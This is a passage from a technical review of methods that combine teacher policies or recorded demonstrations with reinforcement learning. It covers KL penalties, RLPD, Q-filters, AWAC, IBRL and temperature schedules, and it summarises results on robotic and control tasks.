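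ARAC is a version of SAC for teams of agents that move around a map of connected points. It keeps SAC's entropy bonus and adds the teacher penalty to both the actor's loss and the critics' targets. In one game, two pursuers had to catch an evader on maps with 50 to 250 points, and earned a reward only for a capture. The teacher took the shortest path toward the evader and succeeded 27% of the time, since on a map with loops the pursuers could chase the evader in circles forever. ARAC reached nearly 100% success within about 5,000 to 7,500 episodes. Without the teacher penalty, success stayed low for roughly the first 8,000 training steps.

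In a second game, two teams of three fought each other. The teacher attacked the nearest enemy in range or moved toward one, and won 48% of the time. ARAC again won close to 100% of the time after about 20,000 episodes. With teams of four or five, its success rate was above 60%.

ARAC also adjusts β during training, raising it when the divergence from the teacher is above a set limit and lowering it when it is below. Shi and colleagues say this reduces the learner's dependence on a flawed teacher. ARAC learned faster than an online version of Wu and colleagues' method with a fixed weight, although Wu and colleagues had found a modest advantage for fixed weights in their offline tests. The ARAC results come from three runs per method in simulated games, and the paper doesn't directly compare the two directions of KL. The results show that the forward penalty lets a learner use a deterministic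 teacher and far outperform it, but not whether a bell curve around the teacher's action would have worked as well.

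## How are recorded demonstrations combined with the learner's own experience?

Often the only teacher available is a file of recorded attempts, and most ways of using such a file need no KL penalty. The main ones differ in what they change and in what they need from the recordings:

| Method | What it changes | Are rewards needed in the recordings? | Must the recordings be near-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
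| Replay seeding | Puts the recordings in the replay buffer before training | Yes | No, but some should succeed if the reward is sparse |
| Symmetric sampling | Draws half of every batch from the recordings | Yes | No, but some should succeed if the reward is sparse |
| Actor pretraining | Starts the actor as a clone of the expert | No | Yes |
| Cloning loss with a Q-filter | Copies the expert where the critic rates the expert's action higher | Yes, for the critic | No, it tolerates some mistakes |
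| Advantage weighting | Copies the better actions in the buffer | Yes | No |
| Imitation bootstrapping | Lets the critic choose between a cloned and a learned action | Yes, for the critic | The clone should at least sometimes succeed |

None of these methods needs the expert once recording ends. Sparse rewards are easy to add to the recordings because someone only has to mark the final step of each successful demonstration.

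### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

Replay seeding loads the demonstrations into the buffer before training starts. *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues, 2017) did this with DDPG, an older actor-critic method that adds exploration noise to the single action its policy outputs. A person guided a robot arm by hand to record 100 demonstrations for each of four simulated insertion tasks, such as pushing a clip into its housing. Each demonstration took about 25 steps, and the only reward was 10 points for a complete insertion.

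Each demonstration therefore contains one rewarded transition, and an ordinary Bellman update passes that reward back only one step. Vecerik and colleagues sped this up by also training the critic on n-step returns:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, π(sₙ)).

With n = 5, one update carries a reward back five steps. But the formula credits the first action with rewards that depended on the next four recorded actions, which the current policy might not take. The method also uses prioritised replay, which draws a transition more often when the critic's last prediction for it was far off, with some extra priority for demonstrations.

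The seeded learner beat plain DDPG on all four tasks, even when DDPG had a hand-tuned dense reward. It usually finished the insertion in a quarter to half the steps the human needed. On the clip task, it could learn from a single demonstration, and the benefit of adding more levelled off between 50 and 100 demonstrations.

Without extra priority, seeded demonstrations soon become rare in the batches. A hundred demonstrations of 25 steps each contain 2,500 transitions. Once the learner has added 100,000 of its own, a random batch of 256 contains about six expert transitions.

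Symmetric sampling always draws half of each batch, 128 samples, from the recordings and the other half from the learner's own buffer. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) used it in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* as part of a version of SAC called RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data).

This change alone made SAC unstable on hard tasks. The critics' targets use the policy's next action, which may be untried. If the critics overestimate its value, the error enters the targets and the policy moves toward that action, so the estimates can keep climbing. RLPD limits this with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each critic to a fixed size, so the estimate for any action cannot exceed a bound set by the weights of the critic's last layer. The policy can still explore freely. RLPD also trains ten critics and can make many updates per environment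 step to learn more from the recordings.

Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on three sparse-reward tasks in which a simulated robot hand spins a pen, opens a door or moves a ball. It did better than earlier methods with only 22 human demonstrations. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of the three tasks. RLPD also solved six maze tasks with a four-legged robot, although the recordings contained only mediocre behaviour. It did so within 300,000 steps, less than a third of the number given to earlier methods.

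They also directly compared symmetric sampling with seeding. With the human demonstrations, symmetric sampling explored better on the pen task. On the door task both explored equally well, but seeding gave more variable results. When the recordings were plentiful but mediocre, the seeded learner improved early and then stalled, probably because too little of each batch came from its own recent experience. The exact share of recorded data in each batch mattered little, and 50% was the best compromise.

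Two standard features of SAC hurt performance in the hardest tests. Keeping the entropy bonus in the critics' targets always made results worse, which agrees with what Yu and colleagues found. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates also made results worse on the hardest maze task, but in safety-critical control it offers some protection against overrating a dangerous action.

RLPD spread quickly. *SERL* (2024), a software toolkit for training real robots, uses it as its core algorithm, and in 2026 *XQCfD* still draws half of its training data from recordings and half from the learner's own experience. Other successors change which data the learner uses, or when. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) argues that drawing each half at random wastes updates on redundant transitions. It instead selects transitions partly by advantage, which is how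 much better an action is than the policy's average. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a million updates on the recordings before the learner acts, followed by a transitional stage of 25,000 steps.

RLPD's actor starts with random weights, so on a system like the insulin pump, its first doses are as haphazard as those of ordinary SAC. The recordings shorten this dangerous period but don't remove it.

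### Why a cloned policy loses its skill

It seems natural to start the actor as a clone of the expert instead. The clone may already be quite competent, but when reinforcement learning begins, the competence often disappears within a few updates. This is unlearning, and it happens in four steps:

1. The critic starts with random weights, so its ranking of actions is an accident. If the clone takes a good action A 98% of the time and a bad action B 2% of the time, the critic may still rate B higher by 0.3.
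2. The actor follows the critic. The policy that minimises SAC's actor loss is proportional to exp(Q/α), and the clone's probabilities appear nowhere in it. At α = 0.2, that policy takes B 82% of the time. Even if the critic rated A and B equally, the entropy bonus would pull the actor toward an even split.
3. The changed policy reaches states that the expert never visited, and fails there. If the reward is sparse, these failures teach the critic very little.
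4. A chance success eventually gives the critic something to learn from. By then the actor no longer has the skill that would have made success common.

Cloning only supplied the actor's starting weights, and the loss has no term that keeps the actor close to them. With a KL penalty toward the cloned policy at the same α, the same error of 0.3 would raise B's share only from 2% to about 8%.

In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017), a policy cloned from demonstrations controlled a simulated robot arm and stacked two blocks in 65% of attempts and three blocks in 1%. Further training with DDPG improved neither figure, because the untrained critic destroyed the actor's skill in the first epoch.

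In *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* by Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2020), DDPG performed worse when it started from a behavior clone. On a simulated lunar lander with a dense reward, it averaged 153 points over training when it started from scratch and −57 when it started from a clone. The clone itself scored −49. These averages come from three runs with a wide spread, but they show no benefit from starting with a clone.

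### Pretraining the critic

The remedy, on this account, is to train the critic before updating the actor. *XQCfD* trains the critic on the demonstrations, using the cloned policy as the actor, so that the actor and critic agree at the start.

The critic can learn the value of the expert's actions from expert recordings, but these contain few examples of worse actions, so its estimates for other actions remain guesses. Nair and colleagues tried training the critic on stored data first, but this also failed without data from the current policy.

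A better source is the starting policy's own attempts, including its mistakes. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes such a warm-up for residual learning, in which the learner adds corrections to the output of an existing base policy. The base policy first collects 20,000 transitions. The critic then trains on them for 10,000 updates while the correction stays frozen near zero. After that, the critic and the correction learn together.

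Pretraining can improve a controller's initial performance, as a wind-farm study shows. Turbines at the front of a farm slow the wind for those behind, and a controller can raise total output by turning some turbines slightly away from the wind. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations*, Nilsen, Quick and colleagues (2026) pretrained SAC's actor and critic on 10, 50 or 200 simulated episodes run by a conventional optimiser that had perfect knowledge of the wind. Without pretraining, SAC's initial output was about 12% below that of turbines that simply face the wind, but after pretraining on 50 or 200 episodes it was about the same.

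The advantage did not last, and by 250,000 steps all versions had gained roughly 4%. By 500,000 steps they had passed 6%, slightly ahead of a conventional lookup table. At 250,000 steps, the version with only ten expert episodes had gained 4.64%, against 3.78% for the versions with larger datasets. Nilsen and colleagues suggest that more data may have tied the learner too closely to the optimiser, but with five runs per version the difference could be due to chance.

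The study is weaker evidence about unlearning. The good initial performance is that of the cloned policy before any reinforcement learning, and Nilsen and colleagues saved policies for evaluation only every 250,000 steps, so a collapse and recovery between saves would not appear in the results. They also didn't test a pretrained actor with an untrained critic.

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) pretrained a critic on 64 robot tasks and tested it on new scenes and objects. It began with a much higher success rate than a critic trained from scratch, but the latter caught up within one iteration and then overtook it. The paper suggests that the pretrained network may have lost some of its ability to learn, but does not test this explanation.

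### Copying the expert throughout training

Instead of relying on a good start, the learner can keep imitating while it learns. The actor then minimises a sum of two losses:

−Q(s, π(s)), averaged over the whole batch, plus λ‖π(s) − a_expert‖², averaged over the demonstrations,

where λ sets the weight of imitation. For a policy with a fixed width, the squared error is the forward KL in another form. It differs from the ARAC penalty in where it applies: only in states that the expert visited. Elsewhere the learner gets no direct guidance.

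Goecks and colleagues used this loss in their Cycle-of-Learning method. They pretrained the actor and critic together on human demonstrations, then drew 25% of every later batch from the demonstrations and 75% from the learner's experience. They used the same losses in both phases. On the lunar lander, the method averaged 262 points over training.

They then removed one part at a time. Without pretraining, the learner started badly but caught up after several hundred thousand steps, and still averaged 253. Without the imitation loss, it did well for the first few hundred thousand steps, then deteriorated and collapsed several times, averaging −106. Pretraining the critic thus helped the learner early in training but did not keep it stable, and the continuing imitation loss mattered far more.

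Prioritised replay worked as well as the fixed 25% share when the reward was dense, but its learning broke down after about 1.3 million steps when the reward came only at the end of each episode. On a sparse-reward task of landing a simulated drone in gusty wind, Cycle-of-Learning started out performing better than the clone and kept improving, while plain DDPG almost never succeeded. The design also lets a person take over at any time and adds the correction to the demonstrations, but these experiments did not test that.

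A permanent imitation loss has the drawback that it copies the expert's mistakes too. Nair and colleagues dealt with this by adding a Q-filter, which multiplies the squared error for each demonstration by

1 if Q(s, a_expert) > Q(s, π(s)), and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the expert gave four units and the learner would give six. If the critic rates the expert's dose at −11 and the learner's at −12, the loss pulls the learner toward four units. Once the learner finds a dose that the critic rates at −10.5, above the expert's −11, the pull stops. The influence of the demonstrations therefore fades state by state, without a preset schedule.

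With 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality and a reward only for a complete stack, this method stacked both two and three blocks in 99% of attempts. It also used hindsight experience replay, which stores each failed attempt a second time as if the place where the block ended up had been the goal. Without demonstrations, hindsight replay never succeeded. The method stacked four blocks in only 1% of attempts, but starting some training episodes from states in the middle of a demonstration raised this to 54%. Like the curriculum methods described earlier, starting mid-demonstration requires a simulator that can start from any state.

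Without the imitation loss, the learner learned to stack three blocks roughly half as fast and had no success on longer tasks. The filter had a smaller effect, speeding up learning on three blocks but giving mixed results on taller stacks. The figures for two and three blocks are medians of the best results from each of five runs, and those for taller stacks come from one or two runs.

The Q-filter depends on the critic, which is least reliable at the start. When the critic overrates the learner's action, the filter turns off imitation in the states where the learner is unlearning the demonstrated behavior. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), every result was worse with a Q-filter than with a smoothly decreasing imitation weight. The paper lists early critic errors and abrupt switching as possible causes. *SCAPE* (2021)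 also notes that the on-off switch tends to make the gradients oscillate.

One repair is to add a margin. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) keeps the imitation loss on as long as

Q(s, a_expert) > Q(s, π(s)) − ε|Q(s, π(s))|.

With ε = 0.1 and the learner's dose valued at −10.5, the threshold falls to −11.55. The expert's dose, valued at −11, is still above the threshold, so the learner keeps copying it. The learner therefore needs a larger advantage over the expert before it stops copying.

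Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues (2026) instead use a fixed schedule in *OASIS*, a navigation system for mobile robots. SAC picks a nearby target point, and a model predictive controller steers the robot there around static and moving obstacles. The teacher is a simple program that scores 72 directions by progress toward the goal and distance from obstacles. The learner can query it in any state.

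The actor first learns by cloning the teacher's demonstrations. During training, the teacher's action replaces the learner's with a probability that starts at 25% and falls to 17% over the 1,600 episodes. The actor's loss also includes the squared distance between its actions and the teacher's demonstrated actions, with a weight that starts at 3 and falls to a floor of 0.15 after 4,750 updates. At test time, the learner acts alone.

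OASIS reached the goal in 77.4% of 500 test episodes, compared with 68.4% when the same controller aimed straight for the final goal. This comparison covers the whole learned system, and the experiments cannot show how much the demonstrations contributed because all the learned versions had the same teacher. The main result is that telling the policy whether the controller had recently failed to find a solution raised success from 70.6% to 77.4%. Even the best version collided or left the permitted area in 19.2% of episodes.

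### Copying the better actions

In all the methods so far, the actor also climbs the critic's estimates directly, so it can move to an action that nobody has tried. Advantage-weighted actor-critic removes this route. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, start from a constrained problem: find the policy with the highest advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) whose KL divergence from the data in the buffer stays below a limit. The solution is the reweighting formula again, with the buffer's mixture of past policies π_β as the reference:

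π\*(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) exp(A(s, a)/λ).

Fitting a network to π_β is difficult, because the mixture changes as new data arrive. AWAC avoids this by using the forward KL to fit the actor to π\*, which leaves only an average over stored transitions. The actor maximises

log π(a|s) × exp(A(s, a)/λ), averaged over the buffer.

This is weighted behavioural cloning. At λ = 0.5, an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of 2.7, and one with an advantage of −0.5 gets 0.37, so the better action counts about seven times as much. A random critic can assign bad weights, but the actor only copies actions in the buffer. New actions enter the buffer when the learner samples around its current behaviour, which makes improvement more gradual.

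The *AWAC* experiments first showed the problem on a simulated running robot, using 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker attempts by a policy cloned from the expert. SAC learned about as slowly with these data as without them. When SAC started from a cloned policy, its performance dropped at first and then resembled that of SAC trained from scratch.

For each robot-hand task, AWAC started with 25 human demonstrations and 500 attempts by a clone, a policy trained to imitate those demonstrations. It solved the pen task in 120,000 steps, or about 20 minutes of real time, and learned the door and ball tasks, which most other methods could not solve in the time allowed. Its policies also improved with training on three real robots. To learn to open a drawer, for example, it started with ten demonstrations and 500 attempts by a clone.

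The diagnosis needs revising in light of RLPD. Ball and colleagues also found that SAC made poor use of recorded data, but they fixed this mostly by changing the critic and the batches, without constraining the actor. So an unstable critic seems to explain much of SAC's failure. AWAC's constraint on the actor may still be valuable where untried actions are dangerous, but its strength, set by λ, is hard to choose, as the AWAC paper acknowledges. If λ is too large, the actor copies good and bad actions almost equally. If it is too small, a few actions with overestimated advantages dominate the actor's updates.

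### Letting the critic choose

A last approach avoids unlearning by never training the clone again. In imitation-bootstrapped reinforcement learning (IBRL), which Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023) introduced in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, the clone stays in its own frozen network while a separate actor learns from scratch. At each step both propose an action, and the robot takes the one with the higher estimated value:

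a = whichever of a_clone and a_learner has the higher Q̄(s, a).

The critic's target makes the same choice in the next state:

y = r + γ max(Q̄(s′, a′_clone), Q̄(s′, a′_learner)).

With γ = 0.99, if the clone's next action is worth 0.6 and the learner's 0.2, the target is 0.594 instead of the ordinary 0.198. The critic therefore assigns value to reaching any state from which the clone can complete the task, even before the learner can. Hu and colleagues found that removing either use of the clone reduced performance, with a larger drop when it was removed from the target.

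On four fairly easy simulated tasks with three demonstrations each, IBRL performed about as well as a pretrained actor that kept an imitation loss, and both solved all four within 40,000 steps. Differences appeared on harder tasks. When the task was to fit a square nut onto a peg, with 50 demonstrations, only IBRL solved it from camera images within 500,000 steps, while RLPD and the pretrained actor stayed below 60% success.

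On real robots, each final policy had 20 test attempts per task. IBRL opened a drawer in 95% of them after 30 demonstrations and 16,000 steps of practice. On the harder task of hanging a cloth on a hook, IBRL succeeded in 85% of attempts after 30 demonstrations and 30,000 steps, compared with 65% for the clone and 35% for the better of the two other reinforcement learners. In a simpler task, picking up a foam block, the researchers placed the block at the edge of the camera's view, where it had not started in any demonstration. The clone failed every time, while IBRL succeeded in 95% of attempts.

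Some of the gain in simulation came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the actor's network during training. Adding dropout to the competing methods also improved them considerably, but IBRL still outperformed them. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends IBRL to teams of robots, using a cloning method that needs only one human demonstrator.

IBRL's rule may never try the best action if the critic initially underestimates that action's value. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested a soft version that picks each proposal with probability proportional to exp(βQ). With β = 10 and Q-values of 0.6 and 0.5, it picks the higher-valued action 73% of the time. This version worked better when the learner received exact positions instead of images.

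The opposite error is more dangerous. Exploration noise can take the robot into a state that no demonstration covers, where the critic has no training data for either proposed action. It may then overrate a wild action from the learner and reject the clone's sensible one. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and Sloth, 2025) identified this as the main cause of IBRL's failures in its tests. The paper's method, DRLR, makes two changes.

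DRLR first changes how the clone's actions are compared with the learner's. It averages the critic's value estimates for the clone's actions only over states drawn from the demonstrations, where those estimates are more reliable, and compares the result with the average value of the learner's actions in the states under consideration. The second change is to replace IBRL's usual learner, a deterministic relative of SAC called TD3, with SAC, because Shen and Sloth expected a deterministic policy to overfit the demonstrations.

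The journal version (2026) tests both changes separately. In one task, a simulated arm learned to open a drawer from 30 demonstrations and a sparse reward. The original IBRL ended with an average reward of 683. Switching to SAC alone raised this to 2,150, the new comparison alone raised it to 2,475, and both together raised it to 3,053. On a simpler task, filling the bucket of a wheel loader, the differences were small, from 71.7 for the original to 81.8 for DRLR. Each result comes from only two training runs, and Shen and Sloth did not compare DRLR with RLPD.

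The new comparison can favour the clone even in a state where the clone's action is poor, because it averages values over demonstrated states. These states often lie on the way to success, so they can have high values whatever the clone does next. Shen and Sloth argue that comparing averages across different states is still valid, but they warn that DRLR may keep choosing the same bad action if the clone cannot recover from unfamiliar states. DRLR works best when the learner starts near the demonstrations and the clone can handle small deviations.

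Shen and Sloth also tested DRLR on a real wheel loader. They recorded ten demonstrations of an expert loading dry sand, trained the policy in simulation, and tested it on wet sand and stone while an operator drove the machine forward. In an early trial, the packed material resisted so strongly that the boom and bucket vibrated and the policy's outputs became unstable, perhaps because the simulator had not modelled compaction. After they simplified the low-level controller, the machine loaded and lifted material in all 25 test runs. The bucket was 86% full on average with sand and 79% with stone, compared with 94% and 90% in simulation.

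## How does the strength of the penalty trade guidance against exploration?

IBRL and DRLR use the critic to choose between teacher and learner at each step. Under a KL penalty, the balance between the two depends largely on the temperature α. A high α keeps the learner from losing the teacher's skill by following an untrained critic, but it also limits how far the learner can improve.

### Waiting for the first success

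Suppose a task has 20 steps, and at each step one of four possible actions is right. The learner earns 1 if it gets every step right and 0 otherwise. A policy that picks uniformly at random succeeds with probability (1/4)²⁰, or about once in 10¹² episodes. At one episode per second, the first success would take about 35,000 years on average.

A teacher that picks the right action 90% of the time at each of 20 steps succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. While the critic assigns all actions the same value, a KL-regularised learner acts like its teacher and also succeeds 12% of the time. On average, its first success comes after about eight episodes.

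For exploration, a teacher's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy at its worst step on the way to the goal. If the same teacher takes the right action only 0.1% of the time at one of the 20 steps, its success rate drops to 0.9¹⁹ × 0.001, or about one success in 7,400 episodes. Averaged over all 20 steps, it still picks the right action more than 85% of the time, but after 1,000 episodes the learner has an 87% chance of having earned no reward.

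An entropy bonus makes this worse. With equal weights on the bonus and the penalty, the learner takes the right action 1.8% of the time at the blind spot, up from 0.1%. But its accuracy at each of the other 19 steps drops from 90% to 63%, so it succeeds only about once in 320,000 episodes.

None of these figures depends on α, because with a flat critic the learner's policy matches the teacher's at any temperature. But a critic with random starting weights isn't flat, and an error of size e in an action's value multiplies that action's odds by exp(e/α). Suppose the critic overrates one wrong action by 0.05 at every step, and the teacher without a blind spot splits its remaining 10% evenly among the three wrong actions. At α = 0.1, the learner still picks the right action 88% of the time and succeeds in 8% of episodes. At α = 0.01, it picks the right action only 15% of the time and succeeds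 less often than a uniformly random policy would. The critic's errors have again caused unlearning, and a strong penalty early in training protects the teacher's success rate from them.

### What a permanent penalty costs

Once the critic has learned which actions lead to reward, the penalty starts to hold the learner back. As before, J_r(π) is a policy's expected discounted reward. Write D(π) for its expected discounted divergence from the teacher:

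D(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π₀(·|sₜ)) ].

The penalised optimum π\* maximises J_r(π) − αD(π). Let π_opt be the policy that earns the most reward when there is no penalty. Since no policy has a higher penalised score than π\*,

J_r(π\*) − αD(π\*) ≥ J_r(π_opt) − αD(π_opt).

Rearranging this and dropping D(π\*), which is never negative, gives

J_r(π_opt) − J_r(π\*) ≤ αD(π_opt).

A permanent penalty therefore lowers the expected return by at most α times the discounted KL from the optimal policy to the teacher. If the teacher is optimal, the loss is zero. Otherwise π\* generally earns less than the optimal policy, because it keeps some probability on every action the teacher takes, including the bad ones. More data cannot remove this bias, because even a perfect learner would reach π\*.

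For example, suppose an insulin teacher's doses follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4 units and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best dose is 5 units, and a dose that differs from it by d units has a value 0.2d² lower. With a penalty weight of α = 0.1, the optimal policy under the penalty has a mean dose of 4.5 units, so the patient receives half a unit too little on average, however long training lasts. With α = 0.01, the mean dose is 4.91 units.

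In the 20-step task, π_opt always takes the right action, so its divergence at each step is −ln of the teacher's probability for that action. Without discounting, the divergences add up to 2.1 for the teacher without a blind spot and 8.9 for the teacher with one. At α = 0.1, the penalty can therefore reduce the return, which is at most 1, by no more than 0.21 with the first teacher and 0.89 with the second.

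The exact cost is smaller. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026), a paper on training language models, derives the optimal success rate for a reward of 0 or 1. If the teacher succeeds with probability p, the penalised optimum succeeds with probability

q = p exp(1/α) / (p exp(1/α) + 1 − p).

The formula treats a whole answer as one choice. It also applies to an episode if each action leads to a predictable next state and later rewards count in full. For the two teachers, it gives:

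| Temperature α | Success with a 12% teacher | Success with a 1-in-7,400 teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.04% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 75% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 99.998% |

In this task, the penalty can lower final performance by at most αD(π_opt) = α ln(1/p), where p is the teacher's success rate. The learner also waits about 1/p episodes for its first reward. If the teacher succeeds a thousand times less often, that wait becomes a thousand times longer, but the maximum loss rises by only 6.9α. When α is small, a weak teacher therefore lengthens the search much more than it lowers final performance.

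As α approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the teacher's behaviour restricted to successful attempts. *Beyond the Last Loop* describes this limit as the reward-optimal policy closest to the teacher. If several routes reach the goal, the learner keeps the teacher's preferences among them.

### The teacher's coverage of good actions

Can a cleverer learner avoid the long wait? Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied this question for language models. They measure how well the starting model π₀ covers good answers with a coverage coefficient:

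C = the largest value of π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over all prompts x and answers y.

C is roughly the number of answers one must draw from π₀ to get a good one by chance. If a whole episode counts as one answer, C at low temperatures is about 8 for the 12% teacher and about 7,400 for the teacher with a blind spot.

C is at most exp(R/α), where R is the largest possible reward, because the reweighting formula cannot raise any probability by more than that factor. A higher temperature α therefore shortens the search, but only by moving the target policy closer to the teacher. At α = 1 and R = 1, C is at most about 2.7, but with a teacher that succeeds 12% of the time, the optimal policy succeeds only 27% of the time.

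A passive learner samples from its current policy and finds a good answer only by chance. Earlier work that Foster and colleagues build on showed that a standard passive method needs at least about C or exp(R/α) reward observations, whichever is smaller. An active learner deliberately tries informative answers, and the number of rewards it needs can depend on the number of features that describe an answer instead of on C. But Foster and colleagues prove that coverage still limits computation. In problems with enough features, any algorithm that avoids checking a large share of all possible answers must draw a number of samples that grows with C, up to a limit exponential in 1/α. In their proof, a single hidden answer earns a high reward, and the learner must either draw from π₀ until that answer appears or search a very large space of policies.

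The paper's own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of answers from π₀ and collects rewards only for pairs that differ enough from those already scored. It needs few rewards even when coverage is poor, but still has to draw many samples.

A language model can draft thousands of answers without harming anyone, but a controller without a model of its system must run a real trial for each 20-step trajectory it samples. Poor coverage would then mean more trials and perhaps injuries, as well as more computing time.

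Active exploration can still help a controller. Suppose the learner follows the blind-spot teacher except at one randomly chosen step per episode, where it picks one of the four actions at random. It then succeeds about once in 580 episodes instead of once in 7,400. But it must try actions that the teacher avoids, and in a safety-critical system the teacher may avoid them because they are unsafe.

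Foster and colleagues also show that a learner that explores step by step can rely on the teacher's coverage of single steps instead of whole answers. In a 200-step task, a teacher that is right 90% of the time at each step succeeds about once in 1.4 billion episodes, but finding the right action at any single step takes only 1.1 tries on average. The proof needs an extra assumption about the form of the optimal policy, and the learner must be able to return to intermediate states, which is usually possible in a simulator but not with a patient.

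A teacher may also lack coverage because it knows more than the learner. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a maze where one of two cells holds a goal and the other a trap, and the two swap places at random between episodes. The teacher can see which cell is which and walks straight to the goal, but the learner can see this only after visiting a button that reveals them. Since the teacher never needs the button, a learner that imitates it has to guess between the cells and reaches the goal half the time. Here a KL penalty toward the teacher discourages the learner from visiting the button.

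### A constant temperature

The simplest rule keeps the temperature fixed, so that αₜ = α₀ at every step t. *XQCfD* tests this rule in detail. It replaces the entropy bonus in the actor's loss of XQC, a fast relative of SAC, with a KL penalty toward the cloned policy. The policy network also chooses actions more randomly in unfamiliar states.

The tests covered 11 simulated tasks with sparse rewards. In four, a robot hand turned a pen, opened a door, hammered a nail or moved a ball. In the other seven, a robot arm did jobs such as lifting a block, fitting a square nut onto a peg and making coffee. Most tasks had 200 expert demonstrations, and each method had ten training runs per task.

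*XQCfD* showed little visible unlearning when reinforcement learning began. The strongest competing methods needed about a million more steps to match its performance on picking up and placing a can, and about half a million more on moving the ball and putting away a hammer. *XQCfD* was also the only reinforcement learner in the comparison to succeed at all on making coffee and stacking three blocks, though it improved on the cloned stacking policy by only about 10%.

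The advantage of *XQCfD* depended on the clone. On the nut task and another that involved putting away a mug, the clone succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time, and *XQCfD* did little better than XQC with demonstrations in its buffer. On the pen task, where the clone succeeded about 60% of the time, *XQCfD* was ahead by only about 50,000 steps.

Replacing the KL penalty with the usual entropy bonus caused complete unlearning in six of the 11 tasks, and the policy never recovered. In the other five, the clone was weak, and the learner did not need the penalty because it could learn from the demonstrations in its buffer. This is strong evidence that the choice of regulariser matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of losing the teacher from the effect of the added randomness. The paper also doesn't explain why the learner failed to recover even though some methods that started from scratch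 eventually succeeded.

A second experiment varied the temperature α on the nut, mug and pen tasks, using values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Lower temperatures led to a larger drop in performance when reinforcement learning began, but also to more improvement later. The highest temperature could keep the policy close to a mediocre clone. This trade-off is expected from the 20-step task, because a low α makes the policy follow the critic more closely, both early in training, when the critic's estimates contain more errors, and later, when they have improved.

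In its main results, *XQCfD* used α = 0.001 for four tasks and 0.01 for the other seven, and all three tasks in the sweep were among those four. The sweep therefore shows the effect of too strong a penalty on a fairly weak clone, but not how much a strong clone loses when α is too low. These temperatures also don't transfer directly to other systems, because *XQCfD* rescales its rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing α by ten.

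*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained language models with several fixed KL weights and also found that the best one differed between teacher–student pairs. For a safety-critical controller, finding the best weight by trial and error means training several learners, some with too little guidance, and each one adds more failures during training. *XQCfD* lists its fixed temperature as a limitation and suggests an adaptive one.

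### Fading the teacher out

If the learner needs its teacher mainly at the start, the weight can shrink over time. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a fading teacher term to the usual loss:

loss at update k = reinforcement learning loss − λₖ Σ π₀(a|s) ln π(a|s).

The sum is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, and following its gradient reduces the forward KL. The student chooses its own actions, so it also gets the teacher's guidance in states the teacher would never have reached. λₖ is meant to reach zero eventually, so that the student maximises only reward.

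Schmitt and colleagues use population-based training to find the schedule for λₖ. This method trains many agents in parallel and periodically compares each one with another. If the other agent performs clearly better, its network and settings, including λₖ, replace those of the first. The method then changes the settings at random to try new schedules.

The method was tested on 30 tasks in three-dimensional virtual worlds, with scores scaled so that 100 matched human performance. A small teacher network had reached 39.7 after 10 billion frames. A larger student trained with this teacher matched that score in about 1 billion frames and finished at 56.9. By 2 billion frames, the best agent's teacher weight was almost negligible. The student reached a score of 30 about seven times as fast as the same network trained from scratch, but a score of 50 only 1.5 times as fast, so the teacher helped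 most early on. With a separate expert for each task, the student matched the final score of an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, and eventually scored 42.2% higher.

Searching for a schedule is hard outside a simulator because every agent in the population needs its own experience. Here, each agent ran 150 copies of the environment. On a real machine, each would also have its own failures during training.

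A simpler approach sets the schedule by hand. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, reduce the weight in a straight line:

αₜ = α₀ × max(1 − t/T, 0).

With α₀ = 1 and T = 80,000, for example, the weight is 0.5 after 40,000 steps and zero from step 80,000 onward.

*ANCHOR* starts from an actor and critic pretrained on recorded data, then trains them for another 400,000 steps on new experience only. Without a penalty, performance often collapsed soon after this switch. Cho and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by collecting data before the first update, updating the critic more often and penalising changes in the critic, but none of these worked reliably across tasks. Pretraining the critic, the remedy for unlearning described earlier, may therefore not be enough without some constraint on the actor.

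In a comparison on three tasks, the learner collapsed early on all three when there was no KL penalty. With a fixed penalty, it was steadier but often ended with lower success, especially when the pretrained policy was weak. A fading penalty most consistently combined a steady start with strong final performance.

Across the six main tasks, which included ant-robot mazes, kitchen chores and robot-hand tasks, *ANCHOR* averaged 95.7% success at the end of training, compared with 84.2% for the next best method. But Cho and colleagues chose the best of 18 combinations of settings for each task, while the competing methods mostly used published settings, so tuning may explain part of the gap. The comparison of fixed, fading and absent penalties is better evidence that fading the penalty helps.

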